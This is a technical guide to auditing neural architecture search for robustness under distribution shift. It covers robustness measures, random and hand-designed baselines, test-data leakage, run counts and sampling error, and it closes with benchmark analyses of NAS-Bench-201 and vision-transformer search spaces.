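*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) describes updating a network's normalization layers with statistics from 32 corrupted images before the test. This gives the network information about the shift that it would not otherwise have. An auditor can allow this update if such images will be available in deployment, but should then apply it to every architecture in the comparison.

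### Worst-domain accuracy and shortfall

When the test data contain several domains, an average can conceal a bad result in one of them. Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy across the set of domains $D$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{worst}(a)=\min_{d\in D}\mathrm{acc}_d(a)$$

In an invented example, one network scores 90%, 88% and 62% at three hospitals, and another scores 79%, 78% and 77%. The first has the higher average, 80% compared with 78%, but its worst-domain accuracy is 15 points lower. Worst-domain accuracy is sensitive to chance when domains are small. With 500 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the lowest of several such measurements tends to be one that is low by chance.

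Shortfall measures the search itself. It is the difference between the best shifted accuracy among the architectures measured in the search space, $M$, and the shifted accuracy of the architecture that the search selected, $A(S)$:

$$\mathrm{shortfall}=\max_{a\in M}\mathrm{acc}_{shift}(a)-\mathrm{acc}_{shift}\big(A(S)\big)$$

If the best architecture in the space reaches 56% and the search selects one that reaches 50%, the shortfall is six points. Whether that is large depends on how the other architectures in the space perform. If a random architecture falls seven points short on average, the search did only one point better than random selection.

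As with validation scores, the highest of thousands of measured accuracies is probably a little above that architecture's true accuracy. The auditor can reduce this error by finding the best architecture on half of the shifted images and measuring the shortfall on the other half. For ImageNet-C, the halves should contain different photographs, because corrupted copies of the same photograph are not independent.

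### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, such as those by clean and by shifted accuracy. It compares the architectures in pairs. A pair is concordant if the same architecture is better on both measures, and discordant if one architecture is better on the first measure and the other on the second. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ architectures, and no ties:

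$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The value is 1 when the rankings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four invented architectures give six pairs:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| Shifted accuracy | 60 | 66 | 63 | 55 |

W is more accurate than X and Y on clean images but less accurate than both on shifted ones, so those two pairs are discordant. The other four pairs are concordant, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. A search based on clean accuracy would select W, which has a shortfall of six points.

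The same τ can go with a much better outcome. If the shifted accuracies were 66, 55, 63 and 60 in the same order, there would still be four concordant pairs and two discordant ones, but W would be the best choice and the shortfall would be zero. Kendall's τ gives a swap near the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top, and a difference of 0.1 points the same weight as one of ten. Ho and colleagues use it to compare clean and shifted accuracy across 1,000 architectures at a time, or 499,500 pairs. Most of those pairs involve architectures that a search would never select, so an audit should also report the shortfall and a separate τ for the best architectures.

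The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing any results, because the choice can decide which network wins.

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which network will make the fewest mistakes in the new conditions? | Shifted accuracy, weighted by how often each condition occurs |
| How much accuracy will this network lose when conditions change? | Accuracy gap |
| How does a network compare with others on ImageNet-C? | mCE, computed with one pipeline for all |
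| How much do corruptions add to its errors, compared with AlexNet? | Relative mCE |
| Does it do better under shift than its clean accuracy predicts? | Effective robustness |
| How badly could it do at a single site? | Worst-domain accuracy |
| Do its predictions change when the image barely does? | Flip probability |
| How much shifted accuracy did the search miss? | Shortfall |
| Does a ranking on clean images carry over to shifted ones? | Kendall's τ |

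## Designing a comparison that isolates the architecture

A searched network might beat a ResNet on foggy images only because it is larger, trained for longer, or was the luckiest of twenty attempts. To credit the architecture, an auditor has to keep everything else the same and repeat the comparison often enough to tell a real difference from chance. The protocol has six steps, and their order matters because the early steps remove choices the auditor could otherwise make after seeing the results.

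1. State the claim, including the search method, its rival, the shift, the main measure and the smallest difference that would matter. An example is "DARTS selects architectures that score at least two points higher under blur and weather corruptions than random architectures from its search space."
2. Fix the search space and the budget for every method.
3. Reserve the shifted test data, so that nobody uses them to make a choice.
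4. Run each search several times with different seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images.
5. Retrain every selected network from scratch with one recipe.
6. Test all the networks once, and report every run.

The budget should cover everything that goes into choosing an architecture. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) gives the cost of running $k$ searches and comparing their results on validation data as $k(T_{search}+T_{valid})$. It also counts the time spent tuning the search method for a new dataset.

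Validation can take more compute than the search itself. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) repeated DARTS. The four searches took four GPU-days in total, and training the four resulting architectures to choose among them took another six. A rival method should get all ten GPU-days. Repeating the full DARTS procedure five times would take twenty searches, because each repetition includes picking the best of four.

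### Comparison groups

People design search spaces carefully, and in some of them almost any architecture does well. A searched network may therefore beat a ResNet because of the space rather than the search. Comparing the searched network with random architectures from the same space tests for this.

Lindauer and Hutter distinguish random search from random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it unscored. The expected accuracy of random sampling is the average over the search space. Random search should get the same scoring method and budget as the search being audited, so that only the strategy differs.

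Comparing the searched network with a hand-designed one shows whether the search was worth doing. The searched network could beat every random architecture in a poor search space and still lose to a ResNet of the same size. The auditor can widen or narrow the hand-designed network until it has about as many parameters as the searched one, or needs about as much computation per image. Matching both is often impossible, because a convolution on a large feature map reuses a few weights many times. It makes sense to match whichever is more limited in the intended use and report the other.

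| Rival | What a lead over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random architectures from the same space | Any architecture in the space would do as well |
| Winners of a random search with the same budget | Scoring many random candidates would be enough |
| Hand-designed networks of similar size | An existing design would do as well |

Published comparisons don't always include these controls, and *NAS-OoD* is one that leaves some of them out.

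Random architectures can also differ in size from searched ones. In a cell-based search space, a cell full of convolutions has many more weights than one full of skip connections, so a search may do well simply by choosing large networks. A second random group, limited to architectures within about 10% of the searched network's size, would test this.

### What random baselines have shown

Early papers on architecture search often compared their methods with weak random baselines. The random baseline in the DARTS paper scored only 24 architectures and reached 3.29% error on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar stopped training weak candidates early, which let random search score more than 700 architectures in nine days of processor time. The best architecture averaged 3.03% error over ten training runs. A second version of their random search, which scored architectures using shared weights, reached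 2.85%, compared with 2.78% in their own run of DARTS. This reduced the advantage of DARTS over random search from about half a percentage point to less than a tenth of a point.

They then repeated the shared-weight version five more times. The six runs averaged 2.92%, and the first run's 2.85% was the best.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used random sampling instead. For each of eight search methods on five image datasets, they ran eight searches, drew eight random architectures from the method's own space, and trained all sixteen networks in the same way. Their measure was the relative improvement:

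$$\mathrm{RI}=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{search}-\mathrm{acc}_{random}}{\mathrm{acc}_{random}}$$

In 13 of the 40 results, the searched architectures did worse on average than random ones. Only P-DARTS did better on average than random architectures on all five datasets. Some of these differences are tiny. The SPORT8 test set has only about 316 images, so each image is worth 0.3 points.

The DARTS search space left little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from it on CIFAR-10, and accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03%. When they replaced the operations with a deliberately inefficient set, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They attribute the good results mainly to the hand-designed structure around the operations.

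Relative improvement is a poor measure for accuracy under distribution shift, because the same gain looks larger when accuracy is low. A gain of one percentage point is a relative improvement of about 1% when the base accuracy is 97%, but 5% when it is 20%. Reporting differences in percentage points avoids this problem.

Later results for search spaces like DARTS's are broadly similar. Coalson and colleagues reported an average of 97.20% for five DARTS architectures and 96.88% for five random ones. If the spreads they give (0.14 and 0.25 points) are standard deviations, this difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. In their 2026 survey, Shukla and colleagues still say that random search often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget.

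The choice of search space can affect results far more than the search strategy. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model built a separate search space for each task. In these spaces, regularized evolution and random search each did better on three of the six tasks. On a task made from tiled CIFAR-10 images, random search had an error of 11.28% after 160 candidates in the generated space, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 candidates in einspace, a much broader space built from basic operations.

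In some exceptions, the search clearly helped. In *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), ten random architectures did worse on average than the searched one at recognizing emotions from images of eyes. But these are the developers' own results on their own task, so they are weaker evidence than an independent comparison of several methods.

All these comparisons used ordinary test data, so an audit has to run the random baselines again on the shifted data.

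### Size, recipe and inherited weights

*Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) shows how differences in size complicate a comparison. Its hand-designed network has 120,441 parameters and a test loss of 0.57. The best searched network has 48,209 parameters and a loss of 0.54, so a larger size cannot explain its lead. Three other tree searches also returned networks smaller than the hand-designed one, but with higher losses of 0.67 to 0.70, and their smaller size might be the reason.

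Pretraining can be an even larger confound. Downloaded weights for a popular hand-designed network may have been trained on far more images than the searched network was, and some of those images may resemble the shifted test data. The auditor should either pretrain every network on the same data or start them all from random weights.

Augmentation and training length affect accuracy enough to hide a search's contribution. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS-space architectures with ten recipes. The fullest recipe added stronger augmentation and more channels to the plain one, and extended training from 600 to 1,500 epochs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by more than three points between the two. The largest improvement any search had made over random sampling on that dataset was 0.69 points.

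Architecture matters more in a broader search space, though the training recipe can still exaggerate its effect. On the Spherical image task, the network from Jeong and colleagues had an error of 38.71% with its own recipe, compared with 66.37% for the einspace network. Retraining the Jeong network with the einspace recipe raised its error to 58.83%, which cut its lead from almost 28 points to 7.5. On the tiled CIFAR-10 task, tuning only the recipe of a weak starting architecture reduced the error from 69.64% to 57.23%, while searching over both architecture and recipe reduced it to 11.20%.

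Training every network with the same recipe is simplest, but the recipe can favor some networks over others. Li and Talwalkar note that they trained their own architectures with settings other researchers had tuned for DARTS, which may have put the random baselines at a disadvantage. Repeating the comparison with a second recipe, fixed in advance, shows whether the result depends on the first. Another option is to give each group the same tuning budget on clean validation data. For corruption tests, one of the recipes should use very little augmentation.

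Short training can favor architectures that learn quickly. Li and Talwalkar trained the architectures from four DARTS searches for both 100 and 600 epochs, and the one that was best after 100 epochs was the worst after 600. Depth also affects rankings. When Yang and colleagues changed the number of cells in 32 random architectures, the rankings before and after had a Kendall's τ of only 0.54, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places. In the final test, random architectures should therefore have the same number of cells and channels as the searched ones.

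Weights inherited from a supernet are another confound because they suit some architectures better than others. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that the architecture a supernet ranked first was typically only 15th to 19th after separate training. The rankings also varied considerably between supernets trained the same way. An audit that tests inherited weights on shifted data, as Ho and colleagues did with vision transformers, measures the architecture and the quality of its shared weights together.

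If retraining every architecture would take too much compute, the auditor can retrain a random sample. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) describes a suitable design for clean accuracy, with five supernets for each search space and 1,000 random architectures scored with the shared weights. For a shift audit, the auditor could retrain perhaps 30 architectures from scratch and calculate Kendall's τ between their accuracies on the shifted data with inherited weights and with new weights. A low value would mean the inherited weights are unsuitable for ranking architectures under that shift.

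### Which checkpoint to test

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Accuracy on shifted data may not peak at the same checkpoint as accuracy on clean data, so the choice of checkpoint can affect an audit's outcome.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared how networks represent clean images and corrupted copies of them. In the shallow layers, which process the image first, the two representations were most alike early in training and then drifted apart. In the deeper layers, their similarity fluctuated but did not decline in the same way.

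They then varied how they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Freezing the shallow layers early and training the rest to the end gave 42.5%. Returning the shallow layers to an earlier state partway through, then letting them change only slowly, gave 43.1%.

The same architecture can therefore gain three or four points under corruption from a change in how its shallow weights develop. An auditor could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of architecture, for instance by using the last checkpoint for hand-designed networks but the best of several for searched ones.

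In both interventions, the deeper layers trained to the end, so the results don't show that early checkpoints are better. In a checkpoint from early in ordinary training, the deeper layers are still unfinished, which could easily lower accuracy by more than the shallow layers raise it.

The effect also depends on the architecture. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, freezing the shallow layers reduced the average corruption error by 10.8 points for a Wide ResNet-50 but by only 1.6 points for the much smaller MobileNetV2. A checkpoint rule could favor some architectures in the same way, even if the auditor applies the same rule to all of them.

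For the main result, it is safest to evaluate every network at the last checkpoint of a fixed training schedule. The checkpoint with the best clean validation accuracy is also acceptable if the auditor chooses this rule in advance. Results at a few other fixed epochs would show whether the ranking depends on training time. Yang, Shi and colleagues tie their explanation mainly to low-level corruptions such as noise and blur, so it may not apply to drawings or images from new hospitals.

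### Keeping the test data out of every choice

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences a choice made before the final test. If an auditor uses accuracy on the shifted test set to choose an architecture, a learning rate or a checkpoint, that set has become search data. The same happens when a researcher looks at the ImageNet-C results, changes the augmentation and runs the search again. Lindauer and Hutter recommend taking validation data from the training set and using the test set only to report final performance.

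Choosing a network by its test score inflates that score, partly through luck. Suppose that ten networks all have a true accuracy of 20% on a test of 7,500 images. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.7 points too high on average. A larger test set would reduce this bias, but it wouldn't fix a second problem. A choice that really improves accuracy on Gaussian noise may not help with fog, and if Gaussian noise guided the choice, the test can no longer be used to detect this.

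Leakage can also make a baseline look better than it is. Li and Talwalkar report that they scored their random architectures on the CIFAR-10 test set while adjusting the shared-weight search, so the search's 2.85% error may be slightly optimistic. In a related failure from *AutoMem* (2026), which concerns memory systems for language-model agents, the system that random search selected on a small batch of tasks scored 63.0% on the full set, compared with 65.0% for an agent with no memory system.

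The search method's settings can also leak information. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* recommends tuning them on one dataset and keeping them fixed for the others, but warns that good settings often don't transfer between datasets or search spaces. If a search needs new settings for each dataset, it should get development data for tuning them, and the budget should include that tuning.

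For corruptions, holding out a single type or severity is too weak. Gaussian noise and shot noise look much alike, so choices made on one will partly fit the other. It is better to hold out whole groups, and to use different photographs for development and for the final test. Here is one possible split for CIFAR-10:

| Part | Photographs | Condition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search training | 22,500 from the training set | Clean | Fit the candidates' weights |
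| Search validation | 22,500 others from the training set | Clean | Rank the candidates |
| Development | The remaining 5,000 from the training set | Clean, noise and digital corruptions | Choose settings and the checkpoint rule |
| Final training | The 45,000 search photographs | Clean | Train every network in the comparison |
| Final test | The 10,000 test photographs | Clean, blur and weather corruptions | Measure once |

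The auditor has to create the development corruptions from training images, because CIFAR-10-C uses the test images. The augmentation must also exclude blur and weather effects.

A second round can swap the groups, using blur and weather for development and noise and digital corruptions for the final test. Every choice then has to be made again from scratch, because the first round's settings were chosen using the corruptions that are now in the test. If the search uses only clean images and the auditor fixes every setting beforehand, the auditor doesn't need a development group and can use all 15 corruption types in the final test.

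The same approach works for domains. With PACS, an auditor could search and train on photographs and art paintings, use cartoons for development, and test on sketches. With medical data, all the slides from one hospital should go into the same part of the split.

### How many searches and trainings

Repeated results vary because the search may select a different architecture each time, retraining the same architecture produces different weights, and the test images are only a sample.

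Published figures give some idea of the first two. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures from the DARTS space with two different seeds, accuracy changed by an average of 0.13 points. The architectures were so close in accuracy that this changed their order, and the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.48. The variation can be much larger on harder tasks. Jeong and colleagues ran their whole procedure ten times on the Spherical task, and the error averaged 45.21% with a standard deviation of 3.93 points. The 38.71% error in their main results came from one of the best of the ten runs.

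Scores from zero-cost proxies vary too, because they depend on the random starting weights and the batch of images. *Variation Matters* (2025) computes each score ten times and compares candidates with a statistical test. This variation arises during the search, so differences between the results of independent searches already reflect it.

Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation between searches, $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation between trainings of the same architecture, $k$ the number of searches and $m$ the number of trainings for each. The standard error of a method's average accuracy, which is the typical distance between this average and its true value, is:

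$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{km}}$$

If $\sigma_s$ is 1.0 point and $\sigma_t$ is 0.5, running five searches and training each resulting architecture twice gives a standard error of √(1/5 + 0.25/10), or about 0.47 points. If the rival has the same spread and number of runs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.225 + 0.225), or about 0.67 points.

The auditor has to estimate the spread from only five searches per method, so the significance threshold should come from the t-distribution. Each method contributes 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, for a total of eight. At the usual 5% level, the gap must then be at least 2.31 standard errors, or about 1.5 points, to be distinguishable from zero. A smaller gap doesn't show that the methods are equal, because a true gap would have to be a little over two points for this design to detect it four times out of five.

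With the same assumed spread, other designs give these results:

| Searches per method | Trainings of each | Standard error per method | Smallest distinguishable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Extra trainings barely help when most of the variation comes from the searches. The ten networks in the first row are also not ten independent results, because two trainings of one architecture both depend on the same search. Treating them as independent would lower the threshold to about 1.05 points without any additional searches to justify it. The correct analysis averages the two trainings of each architecture and then compares five numbers with five.

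For random architectures, each draw counts as one search. A single hand-designed network has no variation between searches, so training it ten times would give a standard error of only 0.16 points. But the conclusion would apply to that network, not to hand-designed networks in general.

The standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5 are assumptions, and the published figures above are for ordinary test data. Before choosing the number of runs, an auditor should run a few pilot searches on the development data to estimate how much accuracy under shift varies.

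### Sampling error in the test set

More searches don't remove the error that comes from a limited number of test images. For a network with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent images, the standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a network scores 20% on 7,500 images, the size of ImageNet-A, the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.46 percentage points. For the difference between two such networks, each tested on its own sample of images, the standard error would be about 0.65 points.

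Two networks tested on the same images allow a more precise comparison. Images that both classify correctly, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first network gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{paired}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

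In an invented example, the first network classifies 1,580 of the 7,500 images correctly and the second 1,500. The first alone is right on 340 images and the second alone on 260. The difference is 1.07 percentage points, more than three times its paired standard error of 0.33. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 0.66, and the difference would no longer be clear. Both calculations apply only to these two trained networks, so a claim about the search methods would still require repeated searches.

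Pairing can also help with repeated runs. In the ten runs on the Spherical task, the final search step of Jeong and colleagues reduced the average error from 47.42% to 45.21%, with a standard deviation of about four points for each figure. The two sets of results would overlap too much to tell apart if they were treated as unrelated groups. But each run's final architecture developed from its starting architecture, and a paired test showed an improvement (p = 0.014). Two independent search methods have no such connection, so giving them the same seed number may help little.

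Corrupted copies of one photograph are not independent images. A dog that is half hidden behind a fence will be hard to recognize in all 75 versions. If $N$ photographs each appear in $M$ versions, and the results for two versions of the same photograph have an average correlation of $r$, the test is worth about this many independent images:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{NM}{1+(M-1)r}$$

CIFAR-10-C has $N = 10{,}000$ test images and $M = 75$ corrupted versions of each. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, these 750,000 images give about as much information as 32,000 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.25 points, whereas treating every image as independent would give 0.05.

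The auditor can correct for this without knowing $r$ by averaging the 75 results for each photograph and calculating the standard error from the 10,000 averages. To compare two networks, the auditor takes the difference between their averages for each photograph, which also accounts for the pairing.

Testing each of the 15 corruption types separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and the networks equally good, at least one test would show a difference at the 5% level about half the time. The claim should therefore rest on the main measure from the first step, and a surprising result on a single corruption type needs a new test.

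None of these calculations accounts for the choice of shift. For a claim about new hospitals in general, the most important sample size is the number of hospitals, regardless of how many slides each one supplies.

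## Testing every architecture in a search space

Suppose a search selects an architecture that scores 56% on corrupted images. If every other architecture in the search space scores between 55% and 57%, the choice hardly mattered. If some score 65%, the search missed a much better network. An auditor who tests only the selected architecture and a few others can't tell which is the case.

Testing every architecture in a search space under distribution shift shows how much shifted accuracy depends on the architecture, and whether clean accuracy ranks the candidates in the same order as shifted accuracy. It also gives the shortfall, which is the difference between the best shifted accuracy measured in the space and that of the selected architecture. Testing a large random sample shows nearly as much.

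The necessary sample size depends on the question. A random sample of 300 architectures has a 1 − 0.99^300 chance, or about 95%, of including at least one from the best 1% of the space. A few hundred are therefore enough to find out roughly what a good architecture can reach. Comparing two rankings requires some idea of how much Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between them, varies by chance. If the rankings were unrelated, the τ from a sample of $n$ architectures would have this standard error:

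$$\mathrm{SE}(\tau)=\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

This is about 0.13 for 30 architectures, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000.

### The NAS-Bench-201 robustness dataset

In 2023, Jung and colleagues tested all 6,466 distinct networks in the NAS-Bench-201 space. Dong and Yang had already trained all of them for 200 epochs with the same recipe. Jung and colleagues ran each network on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which have 75 corrupted test sets each, and recorded almost 970,000 accuracies in total. Their dataset also contains each network's average confidence, the classes it confused and its accuracy under four adversarial attacks.

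Because all the networks share a training recipe, differences between them come from the architecture or from chance in training. The recipe altered the training images only with random flips and crops, which resemble none of the 15 corruptions, so the augmentation does not overlap with the test. But the results hold only for that recipe, because stronger augmentation might help some cells more than others and change their ranking. The images are also only 32 × 32 pixels, and the search space contains only small convolutional networks.

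For most corruption types, the gap between the average network and the best one widened as the corruption became more severe. Part of the variation between networks comes from size. Jung and colleagues count one "kernel parameter" for each 1×1 convolution in a cell and nine for each 3×3 convolution, so a cell has between 0 and 54. Networks whose cells had more kernel parameters were generally more accurate on corrupted images.

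To isolate the effect of how operations are arranged, one comparison covered only the 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Their mean accuracy under adversarial attack ranged from 21% to 40%. A shift audit needs the same calculation for corruptions, which the dataset would allow.

Jung and colleagues also drew the 20 cells of this size with the highest accuracy on corrupted images. In most of them, one convolution feeds directly into the other. Only 2 of the 15 ways to place two convolutions on six edges have the form they describe, so the pattern is probably not due to chance. They treat it as a first observation, and it would need to be tested in another search space.

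### A different ranking for each corruption

At severity 3, the networks' rankings under different CIFAR-10 corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. A network that did well under Gaussian noise could rank almost anywhere under fog.

However, when Jung and colleagues plotted mean accuracy over all corruptions against clean accuracy, the relationship was fairly close to a straight line, more so than for adversarial attacks. Averaging can explain how both findings are true. Suppose clean accuracy has a correlation of $q$ with accuracy on each of $K$ corruption types, and the types have a correlation of $r$ with one another. If accuracy varies equally on all types, the correlation between clean accuracy and the average is:

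$$R=\frac{q\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)\,r}}$$

With 15 types and made-up values of 0.2 for both $q$ and $r$, $R$ is about 0.40, twice the correlation with any single type. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each corruption and keeps what they share with clean accuracy. The formula uses ordinary correlation instead of Kendall's τ.

Clean accuracy may therefore be a reasonable guide when the images will have a broad mix of corruptions, but a poor one for a roadside camera where the main corruption is fog.

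### What the searches missed

Jung and colleagues also ran four search methods on their table of results. Random search and regularized evolution work as described earlier. Local search starts from one architecture and repeatedly moves to a better one that differs by a single operation, stopping when no such change helps. BANANAS trains a small model to predict accuracy from the architecture and uses the predictions to decide what to try next. Each method could look up 300 architectures. The figures below are percentages or percentage points, averaged over 100 runs. In the last column, the search used accuracy under a one-step adversarial attack instead of clean accuracy.

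| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean shortfall | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C shortfall | CIFAR-10-C accuracy, attack-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured in the space | 94.68 | 0 | 58.55 | 0 | – |
| Local search | 94.65 | 0.03 | 56.90 | 1.65 | 56.57 |
| Regularized evolution | 94.53 | 0.15 | 56.21 | 2.34 | 56.11 |
| Random search | 94.22 | 0.46 | 55.60 | 2.95 | 55.10 |
| BANANAS | 94.21 | 0.47 | 55.52 | 3.03 | 54.88 |

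(The best value in each column comes from whichever cell did best on that measure.)

The searches came within half a point of the best clean accuracy but fell 1.65 to 3.03 points short of the best accuracy on corrupted images. The clean gap is understated because the searches looked up clean accuracy on the test set, the same number that the table reports. A normal search would use validation accuracy and finish a little further from the best clean accuracy. Running the same searches on corrupted development images would also help, because any remaining shortfall would come from the limited budget rather than the choice of measure.

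The methods rank in the same order on both measures, so searching more thoroughly for clean accuracy also found networks that handle corruption better. Local search got so close to the best clean score that most of its runs must have ended at or near the best clean cell. Its shortfall of 1.65 points under corruption is therefore roughly the accuracy lost by choosing cells on clean accuracy. The other methods lost a further 0.7 to 1.4 points because they searched less well.

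The best cell on clean data and the best cell under corruption differ in only two operations. The second cell lacks the first's 3×3 convolution between the input and node 3, and it has a 3×3 convolution instead of a 1×1 between nodes 2 and 4. Going from the first cell to the second removes nine kernel parameters and adds eight, so size can't explain the difference in accuracy.

Jung and colleagues found that changing any single operation in the cell with the highest clean accuracy lowered both its clean accuracy and its mean accuracy under corruption. Even a local search guided by corrupted images would stop if it reached this cell, although changing two operations would give a cell that is more accurate under corruption.

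A shortfall in mean accuracy also understates what the searches missed on individual corruptions. Let $\mathrm{acc}_c(a)$ be the accuracy of architecture $a$ under corruption $c$, and let $s$ be the selected architecture. Then:

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_c\Big(\max_a \mathrm{acc}_c(a)-\mathrm{acc}_c(s)\Big)\;\ge\;\max_a\frac{1}{15}\sum_c\mathrm{acc}_c(a)-\frac{1}{15}\sum_c\mathrm{acc}_c(s)$$

On the left, each corruption type can have its own best architecture, while on the right a single architecture is used for all 15. Local search's shortfall, measured separately for each type, therefore averages at least 1.65 points. The average is probably much higher, because the rankings differ so much between types.

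Guiding the search by the adversarial attack raised accuracy under that attack, from 63.95% to 69.10% for local search, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for all four methods, by 0.10 to 0.64 points. Clean accuracy also fell, by 0.65 to 0.79 points. The smallest loss on corrupted images may be negligible, but no method showed the gain that would have justified searching this way.

### How far to trust the best measured score

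The 58.55% score is the highest of 6,466, so it probably includes some luck. The test covered one trained copy of each network. Retraining the winner with another seed could easily give a lower score.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the 100 best cells all have a true accuracy of 57.3% on CIFAR-10-C, and that a cell's score varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 100 such scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, or 58.55%. Local search's real shortfall would then be about 0.4 points instead of 1.65. If the standard deviation were only 0.1 points, luck would account for about 0.25 points of the shortfall. A few dozen retrainings would show which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

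To solve this problem, the auditor has to retrain the few best architectures and those the searches selected, then calculate the shortfall from the new scores. Finding the best architecture on half the test images and measuring the shortfall on the other half removes only the luck in the choice of images, because both halves use the same trained weights. The 100 runs of each search don't solve the problem either, because every run uses the same table.

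The published figures also leave out the average shortfall of a random architecture, which anyone with the dataset can calculate.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of these corruption tests, so the evidence for this space still comes from the 2023 dataset.

### A sample of 3,000 vision transformers

Most search spaces are too large to test in full, so Ho and colleagues sampled architectures for OoD-ViT-NAS, a benchmark of vision transformers. They used Autoformer, a search space with three sizes (Tiny, Small and Base), each with its own supernet. They drew 1,000 random architectures from each size, copied their weights from the matching supernet and tested them without further training.

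The architectures differ mainly in four attributes:

- the embedding dimension, or width, which is how many numbers represent each image patch;
- the depth, which is the number of layers;
- the number of attention heads, which compare patches with one another in parallel within a layer;
- the MLP ratio, which sets the size of the rest of each layer relative to its width.

The benchmark uses eight shifted datasets: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-D, Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet-O. Stylized ImageNet contains photographs that an algorithm has repainted in artistic styles. ImageNet-O tests whether a network can detect unfamiliar images, so it is not scored by accuracy.

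Testing took about 3,900 GPU-hours. ImageNet-C accounted for 2,958 of them, or about one GPU-hour per architecture, while all 3,000 tests on ImageNet-A took 12 GPU-hours in total. An auditor with limited compute could use a fixed subset of the ImageNet-C photographs to test more architectures.

For each dataset, Ho and colleagues calculated the range, which is the best score in the sample minus the worst. All figures are in percentage points.

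| Search space | Range of clean accuracy | Average range on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Autoformer-Tiny | 1.06 | 3.81 |
| Autoformer-Small | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Autoformer-Base | 0.56 | 2.74 |

The largest range on any one shift was 11.85 points. Architectures that perform almost equally well on clean images can therefore differ noticeably on shifted ones. Ho and colleagues conclude that architecture considerably affects accuracy on shifted images.

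### What a range can show

The range of scores tends to grow with the number of architectures sampled, because a larger sample contains more extreme cases. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 architectures, 5.0 with 100 and 6.5 with 1,000. By this estimate, the range of 4.86 points for Autoformer-Small corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.75, and a sample of 100 would have had a range of about 3.8. These figures are rough because the scores in that space form two clusters. The standard deviation would be a better measure for comparing search spaces, since it doesn't grow with the sample.

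A range also includes measurement error. The materials part of ImageNet-D has only about 500 images. One Autoformer-Small architecture that Ho and colleagues list scores about 16% there, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors of 1,000 equally good networks were independent, their scores would spread over about ten points by chance alone. The measured ranges were 8.50 to 8.99 points. Networks with shared weights tend to make the same mistakes on the same images, so chance probably accounts for much less than ten points. Even so, these ranges are weak evidence that architecture matters for unusual materials. Sampling error is far smaller on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 images.

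Ho and colleagues compare their ranges with the 1.9-point accuracy gain that HYPO, a training method for shifted data, made over another method in a similar setting. Each range is the gap between the worst and best architectures, but nobody would start from the worst. If scores are symmetric, moving from an average architecture to the best would gain about half the range, or 2.4 points for Autoformer-Small. Achieving that gain would also require knowing which architecture is best, which takes shifted test data or a good substitute. A fair comparison would set HYPO's 1.9 points against the gain that an actual search makes over a random architecture on new shifted images.

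The inherited weights are a more serious problem. Ho and colleagues cite earlier findings that subnetworks with inherited weights match or beat separately trained ones. Those findings concern clean accuracy and may not hold under shift. The 3,000 architectures also come from only three training runs, one for each supernet. Any bias in a supernet's shared weights affects all 1,000 results from it, and sampling more architectures would not remove that bias. Training a second supernet of the same kind with a new seed would be a good check.

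### Choosing transformers by clean accuracy

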